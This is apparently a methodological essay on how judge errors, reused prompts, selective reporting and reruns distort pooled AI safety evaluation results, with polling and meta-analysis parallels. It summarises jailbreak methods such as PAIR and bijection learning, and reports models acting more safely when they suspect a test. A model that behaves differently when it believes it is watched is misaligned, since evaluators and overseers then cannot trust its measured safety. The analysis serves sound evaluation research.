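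An expert then labeled 100 of these other runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had caught all 36 violations the expert found, and its estimated FPR was 9.5%. In an earlier calibration of the same judge, on 100 runs labeled by five people, the FPR had been 34.6%. The table shows four of the eight models. The last column uses the same formula with the earlier FPR.

| Model | Violation rate, uncorrected | Corrected, FPR 9.5% | Corrected, FPR 34.6% |
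|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | 61.9% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.4% | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.0% | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 13.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Caldwell and colleagues' correction widens the gap between the models' violation rates. Sonnet's rate goes from 5 times Trinity's to 14 times. The judge flagged 16 of Trinity's 172 unresolved runs, about as many as false positives alone would produce. Trinity's corrected rate therefore includes only the eight violations that the submitted code proves.

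Correcting with the earlier false positive rate would leave six of the eight models with no violations beyond the proven ones. The two calibrations differ so much partly because the earlier runs were harder to label. Eight of the judge's nine false positives in that set were runs that one or two of the five annotators had also called violations. The accuracy of a correction therefore depends on how closely the calibration set matches the outputs being corrected.

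*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* applies the same correction to its rates of false medical statements. A single corrected figure would not show the uncertainty about the detector's errors, so the paper also uses 10,000 simulations to include that uncertainty in its confidence intervals.

### Unequal errors

Caldwell and colleagues used the same judge false positive rate for all eight models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify using a shared rate, because a judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's.

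Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different if its error rates differ between them. In their example, attacks succeed against both systems 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the attack success rates it is expected to report are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system wouldn't reveal the problem, since it is the same for both.

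Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judge errors can also distort comparisons of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines an attack that slightly alters a request thousands of times and keeps the response a judge rates most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to err. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward.

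Unequal judge errors can also hide a real difference between systems. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.80 for two systems but an FPR of 0.15 for the first and 0.07 for the second. If their true harm rates are 10% and 20%, both have a measured harm rate of about 21.5%. A reviewer would see close agreement even though the second system's true harm rate is twice the first's.

### Eleven kinds of harm under attack

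The results of a large benchmark have the pattern that a shared judge could produce. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the models gave unsafe responses to the plain requests and to versions rewritten with 11 jailbreak attacks. A group of language models, acting together as one judge, labeled all the responses.

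With plain requests, the rates for different hazards ranged from 1.56% to 20.31%. Under attack, they ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66%, and their standard deviation fell from 6.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The attacks may have narrowed the range by defeating the refusals that had kept some rates low, which is roughly how Maple and colleagues interpret the results. But a judge that wrongly flagged many safe responses would also make the rates more similar.

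The judge must have had a lower false positive rate in the benchmark than in the calibration set, so its published error rates are weaker support for the second explanation than they seem. Against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of responses even from perfectly safe models, but the rate for every hazard is well below that. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the overall rate of 18.65% under attack gives an impossible true rate of −42%.

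The calibration set was probably harder to judge. It had 859 responses to 15 requests, and if few of those responses were plain refusals, the judge had few easy cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* contains an extreme example of this. The researchers collected human labels only for responses that one judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. On a balanced selection of what remained, four other safety judges performed little better than chance. These results describe performance on hard cases, so they can't serve as error rates for a whole evaluation.

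The results on plain requests put a tighter limit on the judge's false positive rate (FPR). For violent crimes, the judge flagged 3 of 192 responses, so even if all three were false positives, its FPR on those responses was about 1.6%. Across all hazards, it flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests, so its average FPR on them can't have been much higher. If the judge was equally reliable on attacked responses to violent-crime requests, false positives can explain almost none of the rise in flagged responses from 1.56% to 16.67%. Judge error can explain the narrowing only if the judge's error rate increased under attack.

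It may well have increased, because attacked models often answer in code, in a story or in some other unusual form. The results by type of attack provide another limit. The least successful type had a rate of 12.0%, so if the FPR was the same for every attack and hazard, it was at most 12.0%. The last two columns below correct the rates under attack with the published TPR of 0.836 and an FPR of either zero or 12%:

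| Hazard | Plain requests | Under attack | Corrected, FPR 0 | Corrected, FPR 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 3.9% |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | 27.1% | 14.9% |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 26.1% | 13.7% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 7.9% |
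| All 11 hazards | 11.1% | 18.7% | 22.3% | 9.3% |

Some narrowing remains in both corrected columns, where the hazards span 9 and 11 points, so judge error of this kind is unlikely to explain all of it. The overall effect of the attacks is much less certain, because a false positive rate of 12% under attack and none on plain requests would mean that the attacks reduced the true harm rate. All these figures assume that the judge erred equally often on every hazard. If its errors varied by hazard, they could have created or hidden almost any pattern. Having people label a sample of attacked responses to each hazard would settle the question.

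The choice of requests also affects the comparison. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 candidate requests through 12 models and used the benchmark's own judge to label the responses. They kept requests that produced at least two unsafe verdicts, ranked them by the number of safe verdicts, and took the top 75 for each hazard. Two reviewers then chose the final 24. This procedure favors requests of similar difficulty, which should make results for the different hazards more similar even before any attack. It also favors requests whose safe answers the judge tends to mislabel as unsafe. Any other evaluation that reuses these requests would inherit both effects.

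Maple and colleagues grade each model relative to a reference model, which they hope will offset part of the judge's error. A model with less than half the reference's harm rate earns "Very Good" (apart from a higher grade for rates near zero), one between half and 1.5 times earns "Good", and one between 1.5 and 3 times earns "Fair". But false positives pull these ratios toward 1. If the reference has a true harm rate of 10% and two other models have true rates of 3% and 20%, those two should earn "Very Good" and "Fair". With a judge whose true positive rate is 83.6% and false positive rate is 12%, their observed rates are 0.74 and 1.37 times the reference's observed rate, so both earn "Good".

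### Agreement on the verdict

The human labels behind the MLCommons judge contain another kind of false agreement. Nine reviewers independently labeled the same 40 responses. They rated each response from 0 to 2 on both legitimization (how far it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable) and enablement (how far it helps someone carry the behavior out). For most hazards, a response is unsafe if either rating is 2.

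The reviewers' reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. This is possible because the yes-or-no rule can turn different ratings into the same verdict. If one reviewer thinks a response endorses a crime but contains nothing useful (2 for legitimization, 0 for enablement), and another thinks it condemns the crime but explains how to commit it (0 and 2), they disagree as much as the scales allow, yet both call the response unsafe. Similarly, reviewers who give ratings of 0 and 0, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1 all call it safe.

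Some of the difference in reliability may arise because three levels leave more room for disagreement than two. Forty responses are also a small sample, and a single reviewer labeled the rest of the calibration set. Still, the high agreement depends on this particular rule. If MLCommons counted only enablement, disagreements that don't affect verdicts under the current rule would start to change them. Maple and colleagues keep the separate ratings partly so that other researchers can see such disagreements.

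### How many judges a panel is worth

Evaluators often use several judges and take a majority vote, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. The average of *n* independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

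A smaller panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This equals *n* when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ, the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges, for language models that choose the better of two answers. It identified errors by comparing each judge's choices with trusted labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did the same for models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its labels came from 100 human annotators per item.

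| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if the judges had been independent and just as accurate individually. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

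The results for the three frontier judges matter most for safety evaluations, because developers and researchers increasingly use such models to grade one another. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. On pairs of answers chosen to test safety, the three frontier judges had an error correlation of 0.60 and an average accuracy of only 71%. Replacing one company's judge with another's is therefore a weaker check than it seems. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and open-weight judges (0.07 on general questions), and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges.

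Wrong reference labels can make judges' errors look more correlated than they are, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. This may matter for the frontier judges, which were 92% accurate on general questions, since wrong labels could account for much of the remaining 8%. When Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels, the correlation in the ten-judge panel rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, but those judges were far less accurate than the frontier judges. The true dependence between frontier judges could therefore be somewhat lower than 0.56.

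*A Coin Flip for Safety* found similar dependence among specialized safety judges on a balanced set of jailbreak responses. Three of its four judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but each was only 17% to 30% accurate on the responses that the other three judges all got wrong. For some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong.

Shared errors can also change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one kind of answer. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when they counted all ten judges' votes as independent observations, but in only 52% when they treated each answer pair as one observation.

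### What correlated errors do to Q

The same algebra applies to whole evaluations. Suppose *k* evaluations of the same system have a common true rate θ, and each result has an error with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with every other error. We can split each result into three parts:

pᵢ = θ + s + dᵢ

Here *s* is the error that all the evaluations share, with variance ρσ², and dᵢ is the evaluation's own error, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Q measures the distance of each result from the average of the results. Both θ and *s* are the same in every result, so they cancel, and only the separate errors remain. The squared distances of *k* independent errors from their average add up, on average, to k − 1 times their variance. Dividing by σ², which is what each team reports as its sampling variance, gives

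expected Q = (k − 1)(1 − ρ)

The shared error doesn't cancel in the pooled rate, which is θ + s plus the average of the separate errors. Its variance is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A standard meta-analysis reports only σ²/k. As ρ rises, the results agree more closely while the pooled rate becomes less accurate. For six evaluations, the effects are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected Q | True standard error ÷ reported one | Effective number of evaluations | Chance that the left-tailed test raises an alarm |
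|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 6 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.4 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 1.04 | 95% |

Suppose each team tests 200 cases and the pooled rate is 10%. The reported interval is 8.3–11.7%. If ρ is 0.8, the correct interval is 6.2–13.8%, which is not much narrower than the interval from a single evaluation. With the cut-off of 0.01 from medical reviews, used in the last column, the left-tailed test would miss the problem about three times out of four even when ρ is 0.8.

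An ordinary Q doesn't rule out shared errors either. If the true rates also vary, with variance τ², the expected Q becomes

(k − 1)(1 − ρ + τ²/σ²)

In the same example, σ is 2.1 points. If ρ is 0.8 and the true rates vary with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the shared error and the real differences offset each other, and the expected Q returns to 5. I² would usually be low, so a reviewer would have no reason to suspect either.

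### Shared prompts and shared bias

Reused prompts can produce a ρ of 0.8 quite easily. Suppose six teams send a model the same 200 prompts and each collects one fresh response per prompt. Let pⱼ be the chance of a harmful response to prompt *j*, and p the average of these chances. The correlation between the teams' errors is then

ρ = variance of pⱼ / (p(1 − p))

If a model always responds harmfully to 20% of prompts and never to the rest, its ρ is 1, and five of the six teams add no information about other prompts. If it has a 20% chance of responding harmfully to each prompt, its ρ is zero, and reusing the prompts does no damage. Most models fall in between. For example, a model that responds harmfully four times in five to an eighth of the prompts, and never to the others, has a harm rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.78.

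The shared part is an error only if the goal is to estimate the harm rate on the wider set of similar prompts. If only the 200 prompts on the list matter, the teams' repeated tests are useful, and the reported interval is too wide rather than too narrow.

Unlike reused prompts, a shared judge's bias doesn't lower Q. If the judge's FPR is 3 points higher than assumed, that bias cancels in Q. It also isn't part of the σ² that Q divides by, because the usual standard error covers only the choice of prompts and the randomness of the responses. Expected Q therefore stays close to 5 while the pooled rate is wrong by about 3 points. A left-tailed test may catch teams that unknowingly reused prompts or saved outputs, but it can't detect that they all relied on the same biased judge.

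To compare the spread in the results with the spread that different methods should cause, a reviewer needs to know which parts of the method differed. The wording of a judge's instructions alone can move some models' rates by tens of points, so six teams with six judges should disagree noticeably. If all six teams use the same judge and instructions, they lack that reason to disagree, and their close agreement is not evidence that the judge was right. Checking the judge would require regrading a sample of the outputs with people or with a judge known to make different errors.

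### Models that recognize a test

Even with accurate judges and fresh prompts, evaluations may falsely agree because the model behaves differently when tested. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and they may then act more carefully than in ordinary use.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, looked for signs that models suspected a test in tasks that involved a hazard. Among runs with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of those where they responded only once and 6% of those where they kept controlling the robot. Most of these runs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

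If models act alike when they suspect a test, the measured differences between them shrink, much as they do under a poor judge. Suppose two models act unsafely 10% and 40% of the time in ordinary use, but both do so only 5% of the time when they suspect a test. If they suspect a test in 80% of runs, their measured rates are 6% and 12%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 6 because the models differ only in the 20% of runs without suspicion.

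The *SayDo* results don't show that suspicion caused the safer behavior. Models may recognize a test most easily when the danger is obvious, and obvious dangers are also easier to avoid. In one run, a model noted in its reasoning that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it followed the operator's instruction and poured the liquid. Visible reasoning is also an incomplete record. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely for a reliable estimate.

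If a model behaves more safely when it recognizes a test, regrading its outputs won't reveal this, because the judge would correctly label them safe. New prompts won't help either if the model recognizes them as a test. Evaluators would need to compare the results with the model's behavior in ordinary use, or in tests realistic enough that the model can't tell them from ordinary use.

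## Selective running and reporting of evaluations

A reviewer can pool only the results that evaluators publish. Before publishing, evaluators decide which configurations of an attack to report, which results to leave out, when to stop or rerun a test, and which results to check for mistakes. If those decisions depend on the results, they can shift the pooled rate and change how well the separate rates agree, even if every published count is correct.

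| Practice | Usual effect on the pooled rate | Usual effect on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an attack's best configuration | Raises it | Narrows it if every team does this, can widen it if only some do |
| Leaving out unwelcome results | Lowers it if high harm rates are unwelcome | Narrows it |
| Rerunning until a result looks right | Moves it toward the expected figure | Narrows it |
| Checking the code only after a surprise | Moves it toward the expected figure | Narrows it |

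### Reporting the best configuration

Most jailbreak attacks have settings that the attacker can vary. Beyer and colleagues note that papers typically report the setting with the highest attack success rate (ASR) the researchers could afford. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes two further figures. The first is the Variant Sensitivity Measure,

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

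where the mean covers every configuration tested. It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. The second, Union Coverage, is the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeds.

The study tested two attacks on 100 prompts from HarmBench. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after reading the target's replies. The researchers combined three persuasion strategies with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a letter-substitution code through examples and then sends the request in that code. The researchers varied the number of letters the code leaves unchanged and the number of examples.

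| Attack and target | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A reviewer who took the 81% as typical of bijection learning on Mistral-7B would overstate the average by a factor of five. But that average depends on which settings the researchers included. On all three targets, the best configuration left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't in code at all. The six configurations of this kind average 65.7% on Mistral-7B, with a VSM of only 0.19. The other 30 average 6%, probably because models this small struggle to follow the code. The full list of rates by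 configuration is therefore more useful than the VSM alone, and the paper also asks researchers to publish it.

Union Coverage counts a prompt as a success if any of many attempts succeeds, so the judge's false positives inflate it. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 36 safe responses to the same prompt 67% of the time. The gap between 81% and 100% also doesn't prove that different configurations succeed on different prompts, because running the best configuration 36 times might have raised its coverage too.

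The paper discusses the objection that researchers should report the best rate because a real attacker would choose the strongest configuration. It accepts that the best rate measures a genuine threat and asks researchers to publish the other figures alongside it. The objection is sound for a reader who wants to know the worst case, but a reviewer who pools best rates should label the pooled result as a worst case.

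Choosing the best result also selects for luck. Suppose nine configurations all have a true success rate of 50%, and a team tests each on 100 different prompts. The standard error is 5 points, and the highest of the nine results will average about 57%. If many teams do this and publish only their highest result, the published rates will have a standard deviation of about 3 points instead of 5, because the maximum of nine draws varies less than a single draw. The pooled rate will be about 7 points too high, and the teams' results will agree more closely than if each team had tested only one configuration.

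### Leaving out unwelcome results

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on benchmarks for safety, fairness and related qualities. AI News reports that in the index's table of these benchmarks, only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two, and only GPT-5.2 has a result on the jailbreak test StrongREJECT.

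*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, which developers publish to describe their models. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, looked for public cards for 14 image and video generators. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety, and widely used generators such as Midjourney and Grok Imagine had no public card.

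These audits concern safety, but they don't show that any developer hid a bad result. A gap in reporting may mean the developer never ran the test, or used its own tests instead of a public benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reports many in-house safety tests. *Position* also cautions that safeguards may exist even when they aren't documented.

More direct evidence of choosing among results comes from capability testing. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test several models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models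 on the leaderboard.)

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could contribute. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so part of any gain from choosing the best would be real if Meta released that variant. The size of the total gain is unclear, because the paper puts it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

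The same practice would greatly affect a reported harm rate. If a developer ran 27 independent tests of 200 prompts on a model with a true harm rate of 10%, the lowest result would typically be about 6%. None of the audits shows that developers do this with safety tests.

Leaving out high rates also makes the remaining ones look more consistent. The six evaluations with harm rates of 3, 8, 9, 15, 22 and 41% have a pooled rate of 16.3% and a standard deviation of 13.7 points. If the teams with results above 20% don't publish, the pooled rate falls to 8.8% and the standard deviation to 4.9 points.

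### Poll herding in 2024

No published study appears to measure how often safety evaluators rerun a test because the result looks wrong. Election polling has a well-documented dispute over a similar practice called herding, in which pollsters withhold or adjust results that differ from the consensus.

Before the US presidential election of November 2024, polls of the seven swing states agreed unusually closely. NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024), an analysis from NBC News, calculated what sampling error alone should produce if every race were tied. With the average sample of 863 voters, about 11% of polls should show an exact tie after rounding and about 10% should show a lead of more than 5 points. Of 321 actual polls, 21% showed a tie and 3% showed a lead that large. The share with a lead of one point or less was less unusual, at 39% against an expected 32%.

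The polling analyst Nate Silver made a similar calculation that allowed for each poll's sample size. Hot Air (2024) quotes his estimate that 55% of October's swing-state polls should have put the candidates within 2.5 points of each other. According to *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024), 193 of 249 polls (78%) did, and Silver put the odds of so many at 1 in 9.5 trillion. Like the left-tailed test, both calculations test whether results vary less than sampling error allows.

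Pollsters can adjust their results by weighting respondents, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembles the electorate. According to NBC's analysis, reasonable weighting choices can move a result by up to 8 points.

Weighting can also reduce the spread between polls without herding. In Silver Bulletin's *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science* (2025), the pollster Mark Blumenthal explains that people's past votes predict their next vote so well that polls weighted by past vote vary less by design. Princeton Election Consortium's *Herding, or judgment?* also warns that reweighting can be mistaken for herding. But Andrei Roman, head of the polling firm AtlasIntel, told Silver Bulletin that pollsters have a commercial reason to herd, since it is "easier to be wrong with everyone else". Patrick Ruffini, another pollster, says some firms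 have the opposite incentive because unusual results make headlines.

After the election, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research tested the two explanations. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard deviation of polls within a battleground state was 3.5 points in 2016, 3.3 in 2020 and 2.3 in 2024. Sampling error alone would give the lead in a poll of 863 voters a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

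The task force compared each poll with the average of other firms' polls from the seven days before and the seven days after its release. If a pollster copies the consensus, its polls should be closer to the earlier average. Only one firm's polls were significantly closer to it. The task force also reweighted the pollsters' raw data to common demographics and 2020 results, and the variation fell to roughly the level found with the firms' own weights. No one had adjusted the reweighted results to match a competitor, so similar methods could explain most of the agreement.

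Pasek and colleagues conclude that herding wasn't the main cause, and the reweighting experiment is good evidence for this. The before-and-after test is weaker. If a race hardly moves, the two averages are nearly the same, and a poll that copied the consensus would be about equally close to both. Whether or not herding was the main cause, the polls were not independent confirmations of one another. Those from the last two weeks overstated Democratic margins by an average of 2.7 points across all offices.

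### Rerunning evaluations that miss the published figure

A harm rate published by a developer or an earlier paper plays the same role in safety evaluations as the consensus does in polling. A simple calculation shows the effect of using that rate to judge whether a team's own results are believable.

Suppose a model's true harm rate is 10% and each team tests 200 fresh prompts, giving a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If a team's result is within one standard error of the published figure, the team reports it. Otherwise, the team assumes something went wrong and reruns the test with new prompts. Some teams rerun once and report the second result whatever it is, while others rerun until a result falls within one standard error of the published figure.

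If the published figure is correct, about 68% of first results are close enough. For teams that rerun until they succeed, the reported results follow a normal distribution cut off at one standard error on each side. Its standard deviation, as a share of the original, is

√(1 − 2 × 0.242 / 0.683) = 0.54

where 0.242 is the height of the standard normal curve at 1, and 0.683 is the area between −1 and 1. The table gives this and other cases, using the normal approximation. The last column is the average Q for six such teams.

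| Published figure | What teams do | Average reported rate | Standard deviation (points) | Expected Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Report the first result | 10.0% | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 10.0% | Rerun once | 10.0% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 10.0% | Rerun until close | 10.0% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 12.1% | Rerun once | 10.7% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 12.1% | Rerun until close | 11.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 14.2% | Rerun until close | 13.2% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

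When the published figure is right, rerunning nearly halves the spread and leaves the mean unchanged. Teams that rerun until they are close need only 1.5 runs on average. Pires and Branco's model of Mendel's pea experiments uses a similar rule, with the expected value taken from Mendel's theory. Even when every team follows the stricter rule (third row), the left-tailed test with a cut-off of 0.01 would flag the results less than one time in ten.

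When the published figure is wrong, teams that rerun an evaluation until their result is close to that figure reproduce most of its error. With a published figure of 14.2%, they report 13.2% on average, and the small spread among their results makes the rate look well established. If the published figure came from a single earlier test of 200 prompts, with the usual sampling error, the pooled rate from six such teams would have a true standard error of about 1.6 points, with most of the error coming from the earlier test. That is nearly twice the 0.9 points a reviewer would calculate from 1,200 cases.

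Stopping early has a different effect. Suppose a team tests 100 prompts, stops if the harm rate is below the true 10%, and otherwise tests 100 more and reports the combined rate. Teams that stop report 7.6% on average and teams that continue report 11.2%. About half do each, so a plain average of their rates comes to 9.4%. Adding up the cases instead gives

(100 × 7.6% + 200 × 11.2%) / 300 = 10%

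because the teams with higher rates tested twice as many prompts. The spread isn't unusually small either, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. This kind of stopping therefore does little harm if the reviewer pools the counts and every team publishes, although each early stopper's own rate is still too low.

### Checking only the surprises

A team can also bias its result toward the expected figure without deliberately rerunning anything. Evaluation code often contains mistakes, and people look hardest for them when a result seems wrong.

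Such mistakes can have large effects and be hard to notice. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling an invisible whitespace token reduced one attack's success rate against Llama 2-7B by 28%. The code still ran, and the mistake didn't show in the printed responses. Without any mistake, reasonable versions of the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B gave success rates from 71% to 85%. A team that expected 85% and got 71% would probably examine its setup, while a team that got 85% would have less reason to. Beyer and colleagues didn't study whether researchers behave this way.

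Suppose the true harm rate is 10%, but the published figure is 15%. One team's code is correct, a second team's mistake adds 5 points, and a third team's mistake subtracts 5. Without sampling error, they get 10%, 15% and 5%. If nobody checks their code, the average is still correct. If only the teams that miss the published figure check, the first finds nothing wrong, the third corrects its result to 10%, and the second keeps its mistake. The reported rates are then 10%, 15% and 10%. Their average is 11.7%, and their range has shrunk from 10 points to 5.

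Every correction in this example was justified, and the third team's result improved. The bias arose because the second team's mistake did not receive the same scrutiny. If all three teams had checked their code regardless of the result, all three would have reported 10%.

### When attackers and developers favor opposite results

Researchers who propose an attack benefit from a high success rate, and developers benefit from a low harm rate. A reviewer who pools results from both groups might therefore hope that the two biases cancel.

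Opposite biases can cancel in the average, but only by luck. Suppose the true rate is 20%, four attack papers report about 30%, and four developers report about 10%. The plain average is 20%. If the developers' tests are five times as large and the reviewer adds up the cases, the pooled rate is 13.3%. If two of the attack papers are missing, the plain average is 16.7%. The result depends on how many results each group published and how large their tests were, which are unrelated to how the model behaves.

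The sources often measure different rates, so their biases can't average out to a single true one. An attack paper may report the best result from many configurations, while a developer may report results from single responses to unaltered requests.

Pooling also hides excess agreement within each group. If the four attack papers all report results between 29% and 31%, and the four developers all report results between 9% and 11%, each group may agree suspiciously well. Together, the eight results have a standard deviation of about 11 points and a high I², so a reviewer would see strong heterogeneity and have no reason to look for too little variation.

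Separating attack papers from developers' reports only partly sorts the results by incentive. Researchers who propose a new attack want it to score high and may put less effort into tuning the older attacks they compare it with. Beyer and colleagues point out that other researchers usually run the gradient-based attack GCG with its default settings, which makes it look less efficient than it could be. The same attack may therefore have a higher success rate in the paper that introduced it than in a later paper that uses it as a baseline. Researchers who propose a defense want attacks to succeed less often with the defense than without it. A reviewer would have to record, for each rate, whether the people who measured it stood to gain from a high or a low number.

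## What funnel plots and p-curves can detect in harm rates

When evaluations go unpublished, their absence sometimes leaves traces in the published results. Medical statisticians look for these traces with funnel plots, which compare small studies with large ones. Psychologists use p-curves, which show how p-values are distributed below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Both tools come from research that compares two things, such as a drug and a placebo, but a harm rate on its own isn't a comparison.

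### How a funnel plot works

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its result on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, which is reversed so that the most precise studies are at the top. If all the studies estimate the same true value and all of them are published, small studies scatter widely at the bottom and large ones cluster at the top, forming a symmetrical upside-down funnel. About 95% of the points should lie inside a triangle whose sides are 1.96 standard errors from the pooled result.

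Selection can make the plot lean to one side. Suppose again that teams test nine equally good configurations of an attack and publish only the highest success rate. The highest of nine results is on average 1.49 standard errors above the true rate, so the error is larger in smaller tests. With a true rate of 50%, the published rates would be:

| Prompts per configuration | Standard error (points) | Average published rate |
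|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 57.4% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 53.7% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 51.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 50.7% |

Egger's regression measures how far the plot leans. It fits a straight line through the results,

result = b₀ + b₁ × SE

and gives each study the weight 1/SE². In a symmetrical plot, b₁ is about zero. Here it would be about 1.49, and b₀, the predicted result of an infinitely large test, would be about 50%, which is the true rate. Egger and colleagues originally divided both sides by the standard error:

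result / SE = b₁ + b₀ × (1/SE)

In this form b₁ is the intercept, so many reviews describe Egger's test as testing whether the intercept differs from zero.

Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing from the sparse side of a funnel plot. It removes that many extreme results from the crowded side to find a new center. Then it restores them, adds a mirror image of each on the sparse side, and pools everything again.

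### Other reasons for a lopsided plot

*Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) warns against treating a lopsided plot as proof of publication bias. Small trials may show larger effects because they enroll sicker patients, who benefit more from treatment, or because their methods are less rigorous. Safety evaluations could differ by size in the same way. If small evaluations use hand-picked prompts and human graders while large ones use automated judges, their harm rates may differ even if every result is published.

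Chance can also produce a lopsided plot. Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, or with only ten when the studies differ substantially. The tests have low power, so a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out bias.

A leaning plot also affects the choice of pooling model. Small trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack suggested that it saved lives, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, later found no benefit. Under the common-rate model, ISIS-4 gets 90% of the weight and the pooled result shows no benefit. Under the varying-rate model, the small trials together outweigh ISIS-4 and magnesium looks beneficial, so the varying-rate model isn't always the more cautious choice.

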